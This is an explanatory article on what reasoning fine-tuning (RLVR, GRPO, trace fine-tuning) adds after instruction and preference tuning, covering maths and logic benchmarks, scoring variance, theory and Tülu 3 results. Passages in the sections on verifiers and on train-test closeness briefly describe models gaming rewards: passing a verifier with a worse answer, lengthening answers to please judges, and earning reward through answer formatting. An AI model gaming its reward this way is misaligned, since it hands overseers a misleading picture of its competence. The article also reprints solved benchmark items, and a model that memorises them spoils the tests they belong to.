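# Reasoning fine-tuning of language models after instruction and preference tuning: what it adds

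## Instruction tuning, preference tuning and the benchmarks used to compare models

Reasoning fine-tuning trains a language model to work through problems in steps and reach answers that a program can check. Developers usually apply it after instruction tuning, which teaches the model to carry out requests, and preference tuning, which steers it towards answers people prefer. Scores on maths and logic tests have risen a great deal with reasoning fine-tuning, but how much of the rise is due to it depends on which model the finished one is compared with.

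One small problem can illustrate each stage of a model's training. It comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints it with its solution. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many clips does she sell altogether? Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a network trained only to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the loss

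$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which amounts to raising the probability of whichever token really came next. After the clips problem a base model may well write 72, since the web is full of solved exercises. It may also write another exercise about somebody else's clips, because on a worksheet that is what tends to follow. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed to this mismatch: predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks.

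The term has since become looser. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes adding instruction data and step-by-step solutions to mid-training, a late part of pretraining on selected data. The base model had therefore already been trained on worked reasoning before any tuning began.

Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining loss but changes the training text. People write requests with good answers, and the model trains to predict each answer's tokens given the request. For the clips problem, the answer might be two lines of working that end in 72, or just the number. The model learns to predict the answer it is given and writes none of its own during this training. The loss gives the token "72" no extra weight, even though it is the part that matters.

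In preference tuning the training data are comparisons. Suppose one answer to the clips problem is a friendly, well-laid-out paragraph that arrives at 96, and another is a bare 72. A person marks one of them as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model $r$, learns from many such choices by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big),$$

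where $x$ is the request, each $y$ is an answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then trains to write answers that score highly under $r$, minus a KL penalty, a cost for moving its output probabilities away from those of its starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It works on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with both measured against the starting checkpoint. Under either method the correctness of 72 counts only as far as whoever made the choice noticed it and cared.

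InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3, set the pattern for combining these methods. Forty contractors supplied the human data. First, they wrote demonstrations, and GPT-3 was trained on about 13,000 prompts by ordinary next-token prediction. Second, they ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained on the rankings. The third step was reinforcement learning against that reward model, using 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison tested how well the models followed instructions. In the team's breakdown of customer prompts, 45.6% asked for generated text, and maths had no separate category.

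In *Tülu 3* (November 2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues kept this order, used DPO for the preference step, and added a final stage they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this stage, the model receives a reward only when a program, the verifier, confirms its answer. For the clips problem, an answer ending in 72 would receive the reward, but the pleasant paragraph ending in 96 would not.

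### Worked solutions were there already

It would be natural to suppose that instruction-tuned models learned from bare answers and that reasoning models were the first to learn from the working. The history is messier. When Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, every training problem came with a written-out solution, and they fine-tuned GPT-3 on those solutions. (Their "verifier" was something else, a second neural network that estimated whether a solution was right.)

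A year later, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) used model-written solutions in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. They prompted a large GPT-3 model to think step by step, discarded every solution whose final answer was wrong, and trained much smaller models on the rest with the usual next-token loss. Their method, Fine-tune-CoT (for "chain of thought"), is a recognisable forerunner of today's trace fine-tuning, in which a model trains on long reasoning traces (the step-by-step text before a final answer), usually from a stronger model. They pointed out that the filter can keep solutions with unsound reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a guess can be correct.

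By the time of *Tülu 3*, instruction tuning routinely included maths problems with multi-step solutions. About 334,000 of the model's 939,000 instruction-tuning prompts were maths, and GPT-4o wrote multi-step solutions for about 220,000 of them. The model was trained on this data before the stage that used verifiable rewards.

Reasoning models' answers differ from those of earlier models mostly in their length and in what the extra text contains. Lambert and colleagues allowed their models 4,096 tokens per answer in testing, while Ettinger and colleagues allowed 32,768. A worked solution to the clips problem is two sums. In a long trace, the model might restate the question, do the sums, check whether "half as many" refers to clips or to friends, and do the sums again before answering. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, examined such traces and found that models often reach the correct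 solution early and then use many tokens checking it, sometimes abandoning correct reasoning. Trace fine-tuning therefore differs from older instruction tuning in degree. RLVR differs more sharply because it changes what training rewards, although *Tülu 3* drew its maths problems for that stage from GSM8K and MATH, which were already widely used.

### The maths tests

GSM8K contains about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, each requiring two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. Answers are graded only on the final number. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 93.5%, which leaves little room for improvement, and the main results for the Olmo 3 reasoning models omit the test.

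MATH, a harder benchmark introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven: one all-yellow pair and six of mixed colours. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked maths got 40% and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. Extrapolating from model size, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to score 40%, and concluded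 that the field needed new algorithms. Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scores 96.2%. Many papers use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500.

The MATH benchmark includes problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which it rates level 5. AIME has 30 questions a year, each with a whole-number answer, and researchers name the test by year, as in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. New questions every year give some protection against contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, but each year's test is very small.

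OMEGA avoids the supply problem by generating its questions. Sun and colleagues wrote 40 problem templates across arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and puzzles, and a program fills in the numbers and computes the answers. They designed it to separate three ways in which a test problem can differ from the training problems. The test problem can be a larger version, such as counting the rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on octagons. It can require two skills that were learned separately, such as finding greatest common divisors and factorising polynomials. Or it can require a new method, so that a model that learned to count words case by case now has to overcount and subtract. *Olmo 3* reports a single OMEGA average, which does not separate these three kinds of difference.

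### The logic tests

BIG-Bench Hard is the older of the two main logic tests. It consists of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200, and includes only tasks on which no language model of the time beat the average human rater. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that it has 6,511 questions. The tasks cover more than logic. Some are algorithmic, such as evaluating "(not True) or False", while others test understanding of dates, ambiguous pronouns or humour.

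*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) lists further problems with BIG-Bench Hard. Eight of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so a model can do well on them by guessing. Some tasks have shortcuts. In the task on naming shapes from drawing commands, for example, three line commands always mean a triangle. The best models already scored above 90% when the paper was written, so small differences between them are hard to interpret.

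ZebraLogic is closer to pure deduction. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 logic-grid puzzles in which a row of houses each has an occupant, a drink, a hobby and so on, and the clues allow exactly one arrangement. Their illustration has three houses. The occupants are Eric, Peter and Arnold; the drinks are milk, water and tea; the hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. The clues, reworded, are these:

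1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
2. Eric is the milk drinker.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

Clue 4 says somebody is to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker cannot be in house 1, and clue 6 rules out house 2. So Eric is in house 3 and drinks milk, and the cook is in house 2. Arnold cannot be in house 1, so he is the cook and drinks water. That leaves Peter in house 1 with tea. The photographer is not in house 1, so Peter is the gardener and Eric is the photographer.

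With $N$ houses and $M$ attributes there are $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements, which is 216 for this puzzle and about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ for the largest puzzles in the set, with six houses and six attributes. The main score counts a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right, so one mistake late in a long deduction fails the whole puzzle.

### Scoring a model that answers differently each time

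Language models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same model can answer 72 on one run and 96 on the next. The standard score, pass@1, is the chance that a single sampled answer is right. To estimate it, researchers draw $n$ answers to each of $P$ problems, count the correct ones $c_i$, and average:

$$\text{pass@1} \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{c_i}{n}.$$

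If six of eight answers to the clips problem are 72, the problem contributes 0.75. (A related score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right.)

Averaging over repeated runs matters a great deal on AIME, because each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small tests. They advise averaging at least ten runs. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) averages eight samples per problem on AIME 2024 and reports a mean of 27.7, still with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) also uses eight samples. Ettinger and colleagues use 32 and measure a spread of about half a point. A two-point gain on AIME can therefore be a real improvement or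 just noise, depending on how many samples are averaged.

Taking more samples does not reduce the error that comes from having only 30 questions. A model that happens to do well on this year's geometry questions will look better than it is, however many times it is run. Hochlehnert and colleagues also saw scores change by up to 15 points with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, and by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

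### Three meanings of "what does it add?"

In the simplest sense, what reasoning fine-tuning adds is the gain in scores when the instruction-tuned checkpoint is put through the reasoning stage and tested again on the same benchmarks. Users of the model care about this gain, and it is the easiest figure to find. Its size depends on which earlier checkpoint is used as the baseline. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 76.2% on GSM8K after instruction tuning, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RLVR, so RLVR alone added 3.3 points, while DPO and RLVR together added 11.4. The gain also does not identify a cause, because the later checkpoint has had more training and often new problems, and it may write much longer answers.

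A narrower comparison isolates what the traces add by training one copy of a model on the clips problem with its working and another on the same problem with only the answer, "72". Cobbe and colleagues ran an early version with a 6-billion-parameter model, which solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when trained to write full solutions and 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison on 12 tasks. For their 6.7-billion-parameter model, training on worked solutions gave better results on seven of the tasks, with some large differences in both directions.

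| Task | Trained on answers only (%) | Trained on worked solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Date understanding | 14.4 | 60.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 33.8 | 64.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 15.0 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 20.7 | 12.7 |
| CommonSenseQA | 76.2 | 56.8 |

The match is imperfect because the filter discarded problems that the teacher model got wrong. The models are also small and old, and their solutions are short. The results are more useful for showing how to set up the comparison, and that the answer can vary by task, than for predicting how it would come out today.

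The third meaning compares the gain from the reasoning stage with the gain from spending the same effort on further demonstrations and preference pairs. Measuring this takes a control model given the extra conventional tuning, which costs money to train and which nobody wants to release. *Olmo 3* reports a related result. After the first round of fine-tuning on reasoning traces, Ettinger and colleagues continued it on traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, and performance fell. When they paired those same traces with worse ones from a much smaller Qwen model and used the pairs for DPO, performance improved. Evidently one kind of training can stop helping while another kind still works on the same material. But the training that stopped helping was itself reasoning training, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained from additional ordinary instruction data.

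## Why correctness was given a training stage of its own

Language models were already trained on worked maths solutions before anyone added a reasoning stage, so a separate stage needs another justification. The usual one is that neither instruction tuning nor preference tuning rewards an answer for being right, which is nearly true by definition. A second argument, from complexity theory, is that a network with a fixed number of layers can, in principle, solve longer problems if it writes down its working. This argument rests on several assumptions, and even if they all hold, it doesn't show that training will produce useful steps.

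### What each kind of training rewards

Suppose a demonstration for the clips problem contains an error: "Half of 48 is 26, and 48 plus 26 is 74." In instruction tuning, a model that copies the error gets a lower loss than one that writes 24. Developers can remove such demonstrations before training, as Ho and colleagues did, but that changes the data without changing the objective.

In RLHF, a mistake lowers the reward model's score only if the human judges tended to catch mistakes of that kind. Early RLHF also made answers longer for marginal gains in preference rankings, which is a known risk of scoring answers by how they look to a judge. A learned reward model is still the right tool for many requests, however. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of explaining opportunity cost, where there is no reference answer and a good explanation has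 to be clear, complete and helpful.

A verifier scores a response only on whether its result is correct. Lambert's maths example asks for the sum of the primes below 20. A simple pattern-matching rule extracts the number from the marked box, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77, even if the working is muddled or wrong. For code, the verifier runs the program on test cases, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number, and usually gives the reward only if every test passes. This check doesn't need a model solution, which is why Lambert and the other developers of Tülu 3 dropped their first name for the method, reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards.

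Verifiers cover only tasks with checkable answers, and a model can learn to pass the check while giving a worse answer. Lambert and colleagues saw the second problem with their instruction-following prompts, where the verifier tested whether a text obeyed a stated constraint.

### The RLVR objective

For a prompt $x$, a model with output probabilities $\pi_\theta$ and a starting checkpoint $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, Lambert and colleagues maximise

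$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big],$$

where $v(x,y)$ is $\alpha$ if the verifier accepts the answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. The KL term is the average, over the model's own answers, of the log of how much more probable each has become since the start. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. They chose $\alpha = 10$ after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. Their training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. (They also took off 10 points if an answer hit the length limit before finishing, so the reward was not quite pure correctness.)

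Apart from $v$, this is the RLHF objective. To test the case for verifiers, Lambert and colleagues added the reward model's score to the verifier's on GSM8K, at six settings of $\beta$. The verifier alone gave better GSM8K results, and adding the reward model made the averages across other tests noisier. This result, from one dataset and one line of models, supports keeping the two signals apart on maths problems. It doesn't show that they need separate stages, since a developer could mix maths prompts with others in a single run, scoring the maths with the verifier and the rest with the reward model.

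The KL penalty is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. When Lambert and colleagues weakened it, the model moved further from its starting checkpoint and its average score across tests usually fell. Lambert's account of earlier work suggests why this mattered. Methods such as STaR and TRICE had used correct answers as a training signal in 2022 and 2023, but the early methods either did not scale or improved maths and code while worsening performance elsewhere.

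### Learning from a group of answers

A raw reward is a poor guide to how much a model should change, because a model has little to learn from a right answer to an easy problem. Reinforcement learning methods therefore subtract a baseline, the expected reward. Tülu 3 used an algorithm called PPO, which trains a second network to estimate that baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second network. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024, and DeepSeek then used it for its R1 reasoning model.

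Say the model writes eight answers to the clips problem and two of them end in 72. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the mean is 0.25. Each right answer has an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = +0.75$ and each wrong one an advantage of $-0.25$. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the first update to the model's weights then follows

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $y_i$. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so every token in an answer carries the same advantage. For the two right answers this is the instruction-tuning update with the model's own text as the demonstration, and for the six wrong ones it is that update in reverse. An irrelevant remark in a right answer gains as much as the sum that produced 72.

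Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 here. Mroueh (2025) worked out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that, when rewards are only 0 or 1, this gives a right answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of right answers.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage, right / wrong | After dividing by the standard deviation |
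|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on the update. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Training on hard problems wastes most samples this way. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a right answer.

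### How far the reward can move a success rate

Given unlimited training, where would the RLVR objective take a model? For a single prompt this has an exact answer. Choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that sum to one and maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

with $R(y)$ the reward. Setting the derivative for each $y$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, gives $R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$, and so

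$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Now let the reward be $r$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the starting checkpoint's chance of a right answer. Adding up the right answers gives the new success rate:

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{r/\beta}}{p\,e^{r/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Training multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $r/\beta = 2$, that factor is about 7.4. A success rate of 0.2 becomes 0.65, a rate of 0.5 becomes 0.88, a rate of 0.01 becomes only 0.07, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

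The formula also implies that all right answers to a problem become more likely by the same factor. If half of the model's right answers came from sound reasoning and half from luck, that split would remain even after perfect training on this objective. Training would therefore not favour sound reasoning over luck on a given problem. It could favour sound reasoning only across many problems, where such reasoning succeeds more often.

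GRPO differs slightly because its normalised reward changes with the success rate. Mroueh derived a recursion for this case and proved that if the success rate starts above zero and settles, it settles above its starting value. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average success on GSM8K's test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but success on the questions that started at zero hardly changed.

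The formula predicts a much larger gain than the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 showed in training. In that run $\alpha$ was 10 and $\beta$ was 0.7, so $r/\beta$ is about 14 and the odds of a correct answer should grow by a factor of 1.6 million. The model should then practically never miss a problem that it used to solve one time in five. Its MATH score actually rose by less than a point. The derivation assumes that the model can set the probability of every answer freely and that training runs to convergence. Real training takes small steps from a limited number of samples, algorithms such as PPO and GRPO clip each update (Mroueh's analysis leaves the clipping out), and developers stop early to protect other scores.

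It also assumes that each problem has its own model. In a real network, all problems share the same weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. The success rate on a problem may rise from zero because the model learned a useful step on an easier one. "Zero stays zero" therefore describes only the effect of the reward on that one problem, and it can't show what a model may learn from thousands of problems.

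### Trace fine-tuning

When a model never solves a problem, a more direct remedy is to show it a solution. Trace fine-tuning does this by training a student model to imitate the traces of a stronger teacher. Lambert describes two main ways to make a reasoning model, which are large-scale reinforcement learning and this kind of imitation, done as a large instruction-tuning run on the outputs of a model that has already been through a lot of RLVR. The public dataset OpenThoughts has 1.2 million examples, with traces from QwQ-32B. Correctness affects the student indirectly, through the rewards that shaped the teacher and any filter on its traces.

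A student model trained on worked traces doesn't have to solve a problem before it can learn from it, and it gets far more guidance per problem. A trace of 5,000 tokens supplies 5,000 targets, while a verifier returns a single yes or no for an answer of that length. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analysed an extreme case of this difference. The input is a row of $d$ values, each 1 or −1, and the task is to multiply together a fixed but hidden subset of them. The model decides at each place in turn whether to include the value. Any wrong subset gives the right product half the time, however close it is to the correct one. Getting one place right therefore helps only if all the others are right too, and for a model that starts by guessing, it raises the chance of a reward by a factor of only $1 + 1/2^{d-1}$. With 20 values,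 that is an improvement of two parts in a million. Other theorists, whose work they cite, have proved that models learn such problems efficiently when trained on the intermediate steps. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are this extreme, since a correct step usually makes a correct answer more likely.

In trace fine-tuning, the student copies the teacher's detours and mistakes along with the rest. It also trains on continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including errors the teacher would not have made. In RLVR, the model trains on its own output, and a trace in which it corrects a mistake can earn the reward. The objective also doesn't limit the model to a teacher's level. Each pass over the problems produces new answers, so RLVR can reuse the same few problems many times. Lambert estimates hundreds or thousands of passes, compared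 with one or two for instruction tuning.

Several of the 2025 models Lambert lists, including Phi-4 Reasoning, were trained first on traces and then with reinforcement learning. This order makes sense given the arithmetic above, because training on traces can raise a success rate above zero, and reinforcement learning with a verifier's reward can then multiply it.

### Written steps as extra computation

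Both forms of the stage usually lead models to write more, and there is a theoretical reason to think the writing itself helps them solve problems. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the prompt's tokens at once. A longer prompt therefore gets more computation in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many operations can build on one another in sequence.

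Suppose five people stand in a row and pairs of them repeatedly swap places. To work out where everyone ends up, a model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps in one pass through its layers. If it writes out the row after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest row. The shuffled-objects task, on which Ho and colleagues' model gained a great deal from worked solutions, is a problem of this type.

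Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The larger class NC¹ allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Tracking five objects through an arbitrary series of rearrangements is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a fact that *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses in a proof. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this tracking problem at every input length when it answers immediately.

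Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved the same kind of result for two tasks closer to school maths, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They did the arithmetic modulo a prime, so only finitely many numbers occur. To answer problems of every size directly, a transformer of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size. But a transformer with five layers can evaluate expressions of any length if it simplifies one operation at a time and copies out the rest. Each token it writes goes back in as input, so what they call the effective depth grows with the number of steps. In their experiments, transformers that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on enough step-by-step demonstrations learned the full solutions.

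The number of steps determines how much they add. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed, finite memory if it takes a number of steps proportional to the input length $n$, which covers the example of five people in a row. A polynomial number of steps is enough for exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A logarithmic number, about ten steps for a prompt of a thousand tokens, adds very little, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) showed that it keeps the transformer within TC⁰.

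These results assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which nobody has proved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that even a weaker result, that TC⁰ is smaller than P, remains unproven. The proofs also assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, whereas real models use a fixed number of bits. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that lets one position draw on others, and a slightly altered way of normalising each layer's input. Some of the larger step counts are also impractical. Their method for deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, or a million for an input of a thousand tokens, while Olmo 3's limit in testing was 32,768.

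The impossibility results are harder to apply to the benchmarks, because they concern inputs that grow without limit and a GSM8K problem takes at most eight steps of arithmetic. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps helped only on benchmarks whose problems are among the hardest in P. It attributes an older result to the same bottleneck, namely that Cobbe and colleagues' model scored much lower on GSM8K when it was trained to answer directly. That explanation seems premature, because a network with dozens of layers could in principle do eight small sums in a row, so the theorems don't rule out a direct answer. The model may have scored lower because eight sums are much harder to learn from their final result than one at a time.

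A model can also get more serial computation without writing more text. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that repeating layers a number of times that grows with $\log n$ probably takes a transformer beyond TC⁰. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses networks that loop their internal states without turning them into text, and cites a proof that they can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps can, in the same number of rounds. The extra computation isn't specific to a reasoning stage either, because an instruction-tuned model already gets it from any working it writes.

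### Whether training finds the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits on what transformers can compute also limit what transformers can learn, but that proving some setting of the weights carries out a procedure doesn't show that training will find that setting. This is the largest gap in their results, and it raises more doubt about RLVR than about trace fine-tuning, because the RLVR reward doesn't identify the procedure.

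Barzilai and colleagues give a condition for when the reward is enough. For each possible step, it compares the chance of a verified answer when the model takes that step with the chance when it doesn't. On average, RLVR makes the step more likely if the ratio of the first chance to the second is above one, and less likely if it is below one. When the right step has a clear advantage at every point, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. These results come from a simple model of training in which the network chooses among skills it already has and learns only from accepted answers, with no KL penalty.

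They also built a small example in which RLVR learns the wrong thing. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The verifier accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, and it also accepts 2, 2 if the prompt was 1. Always writing 1 therefore succeeds every time, and always writing 2 succeeds half the time. Suppose the model starts out writing 1 with probability $q$ at each place. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability $q$. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability $(1-q)/2$. Starting with 1 is better only when $q > (1-q)/2$, or $q > 1/3$. Below that, training pushes the model toward always writing 2, and its success rate gets stuck at 50%, even though the network can represent the perfect solution.

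Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for a task that a transformer cannot solve in one step if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order and gives a starting point on one of them. The model has to name the end of that chain, and it gets a reward only if it is right. A one-layer transformer that begins with a slight tendency to move forward learns to follow the chain link by link, in time polynomial in the chain's length. This holds only if enough of the training problems start near the end. When they all start far away, the untrained model almost always jumps between chains before reaching an end, after which it is equally likely to name either one. The reward then hardly depends on the steps the model takes, so even exponentially long training barely improves it.

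Including easier problems in reinforcement learning helped Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solve harder systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mix that stopped at 10. Training on very easy problems alone also failed. In a separate comparison, including easy problems still helped substantially when the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training were held fixed. The supporting proof covers a single linear layer, and the experiments with full-size models cover one kind of puzzle.

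## Scores before and after the reasoning stage in released models

Arguments about rewards and serial computation give reasons to expect a gain from the reasoning stage, but not an estimate of its size. Developers can measure the gain by testing the same model after each stage of training, but most release only the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, has published scores from each stage for three model families: Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The stage-by-stage evidence here therefore comes from a single institute, whose teams share data, test software and people. For other developers' models, the only comparison available is usually between a finished chat model and the reasoning model made from it.

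### Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 base models of three sizes, always with instruction tuning first, then DPO, then RLVR. Each cell below lists the scores (%) after each stage, in that order.

| Model size | MATH | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 76.2 / 84.3 / 87.6 | 69.7 / 68.7 / 69.0 |
| 70 billion | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 91.1 / 93.5 / 93.5 | 82.6 / 84.8 / 85.0 |
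| 405 billion | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 | 93.6 / 94.2 / 95.5 | 88.0 / 88.8 / 88.6 |

In the two smaller models, preference tuning (DPO) raised MATH scores far more than RLVR did. DPO added 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, while RLVR added 1.7 and 0.7. The DPO prompt pool included about 35,000 maths problems, and a judge comparing two solutions will often prefer the correct one, so DPO can also reward correct answers.

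Lambert and colleagues found that leaving the maths data out of the 8B model's instruction tuning lowered its MATH score after that stage from 31.5 to 23.5. This 8-point difference is more than four times what RLVR later added.

An experiment by Lambert and colleagues suggests that more preference tuning could not have replaced RLVR. They took a checkpoint already trained with DPO and continued with online DPO, in which the model writes new pairs of answers during training and a reward model picks the better one. The reward model had been trained on maths preferences, and the run covered 200,000 episodes of maths problems. GSM8K scores improved little or not at all, and MATH scores fell. They did not pursue the method far, so this is only weak evidence that RLVR's small gains came at a point where further preference tuning could add little.

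DPO lowered the 405B model's MATH score by 3.5 points, and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. Nearly half of the RLVR gain restored what DPO had lost, leaving the finished model 3.9 points above the instruction-tuned one. Ai2's announcement, *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes to surpass the performance of DeepSeek* (2025), presented this as a sign that RLVR helps MATH more in larger models. That may be right, but the runs differed in more than model size. The 405B run used only MATH problems, because the model was already near the ceiling on GSM8K and the instruction-following prompts had not helped much in early runs. The 70B model also changed very little during RLVR, and its KL divergence from the starting checkpoint stayed well below 1. Lambert and colleagues suspected that the low learning rate was the cause, though the 405B run used the same one.

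The 405B run was also very short. The model's MATH score had risen by more than 5 points after 25 training steps and was still rising at step 75, when the team ran out of computing time and kept the last saved checkpoint. A longer run might well have raised the score further.

RLVR on maths and constrained instructions barely changed scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed test of logic and language, at any model size. Lambert and colleagues give two sets of figures for this test. In one, the 70B model rises from 82.6 to 85.0 between instruction tuning and the end of training, and in the other it falls from 82.7 to 82.0. The RLVR step adds 0.2 points in both, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

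### How close the training was to the test

Lambert and colleagues took the maths prompts for RLVR from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. They put the benchmarks' standard worked examples before each training problem, and their MATH verifier extracted answers by the same rules as the test. A model could therefore earn reward by learning how to present an answer, as well as by getting better at maths. Presentation can matter a lot, since switching from one strict answer format to a looser set of rules sometimes raised MATH scores by up to 10 points.

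Lambert and colleagues set some tests aside and did not look at them during development. One was DeepMind Mathematics, which covers 56 categories of questions in algebra, arithmetic and other topics.

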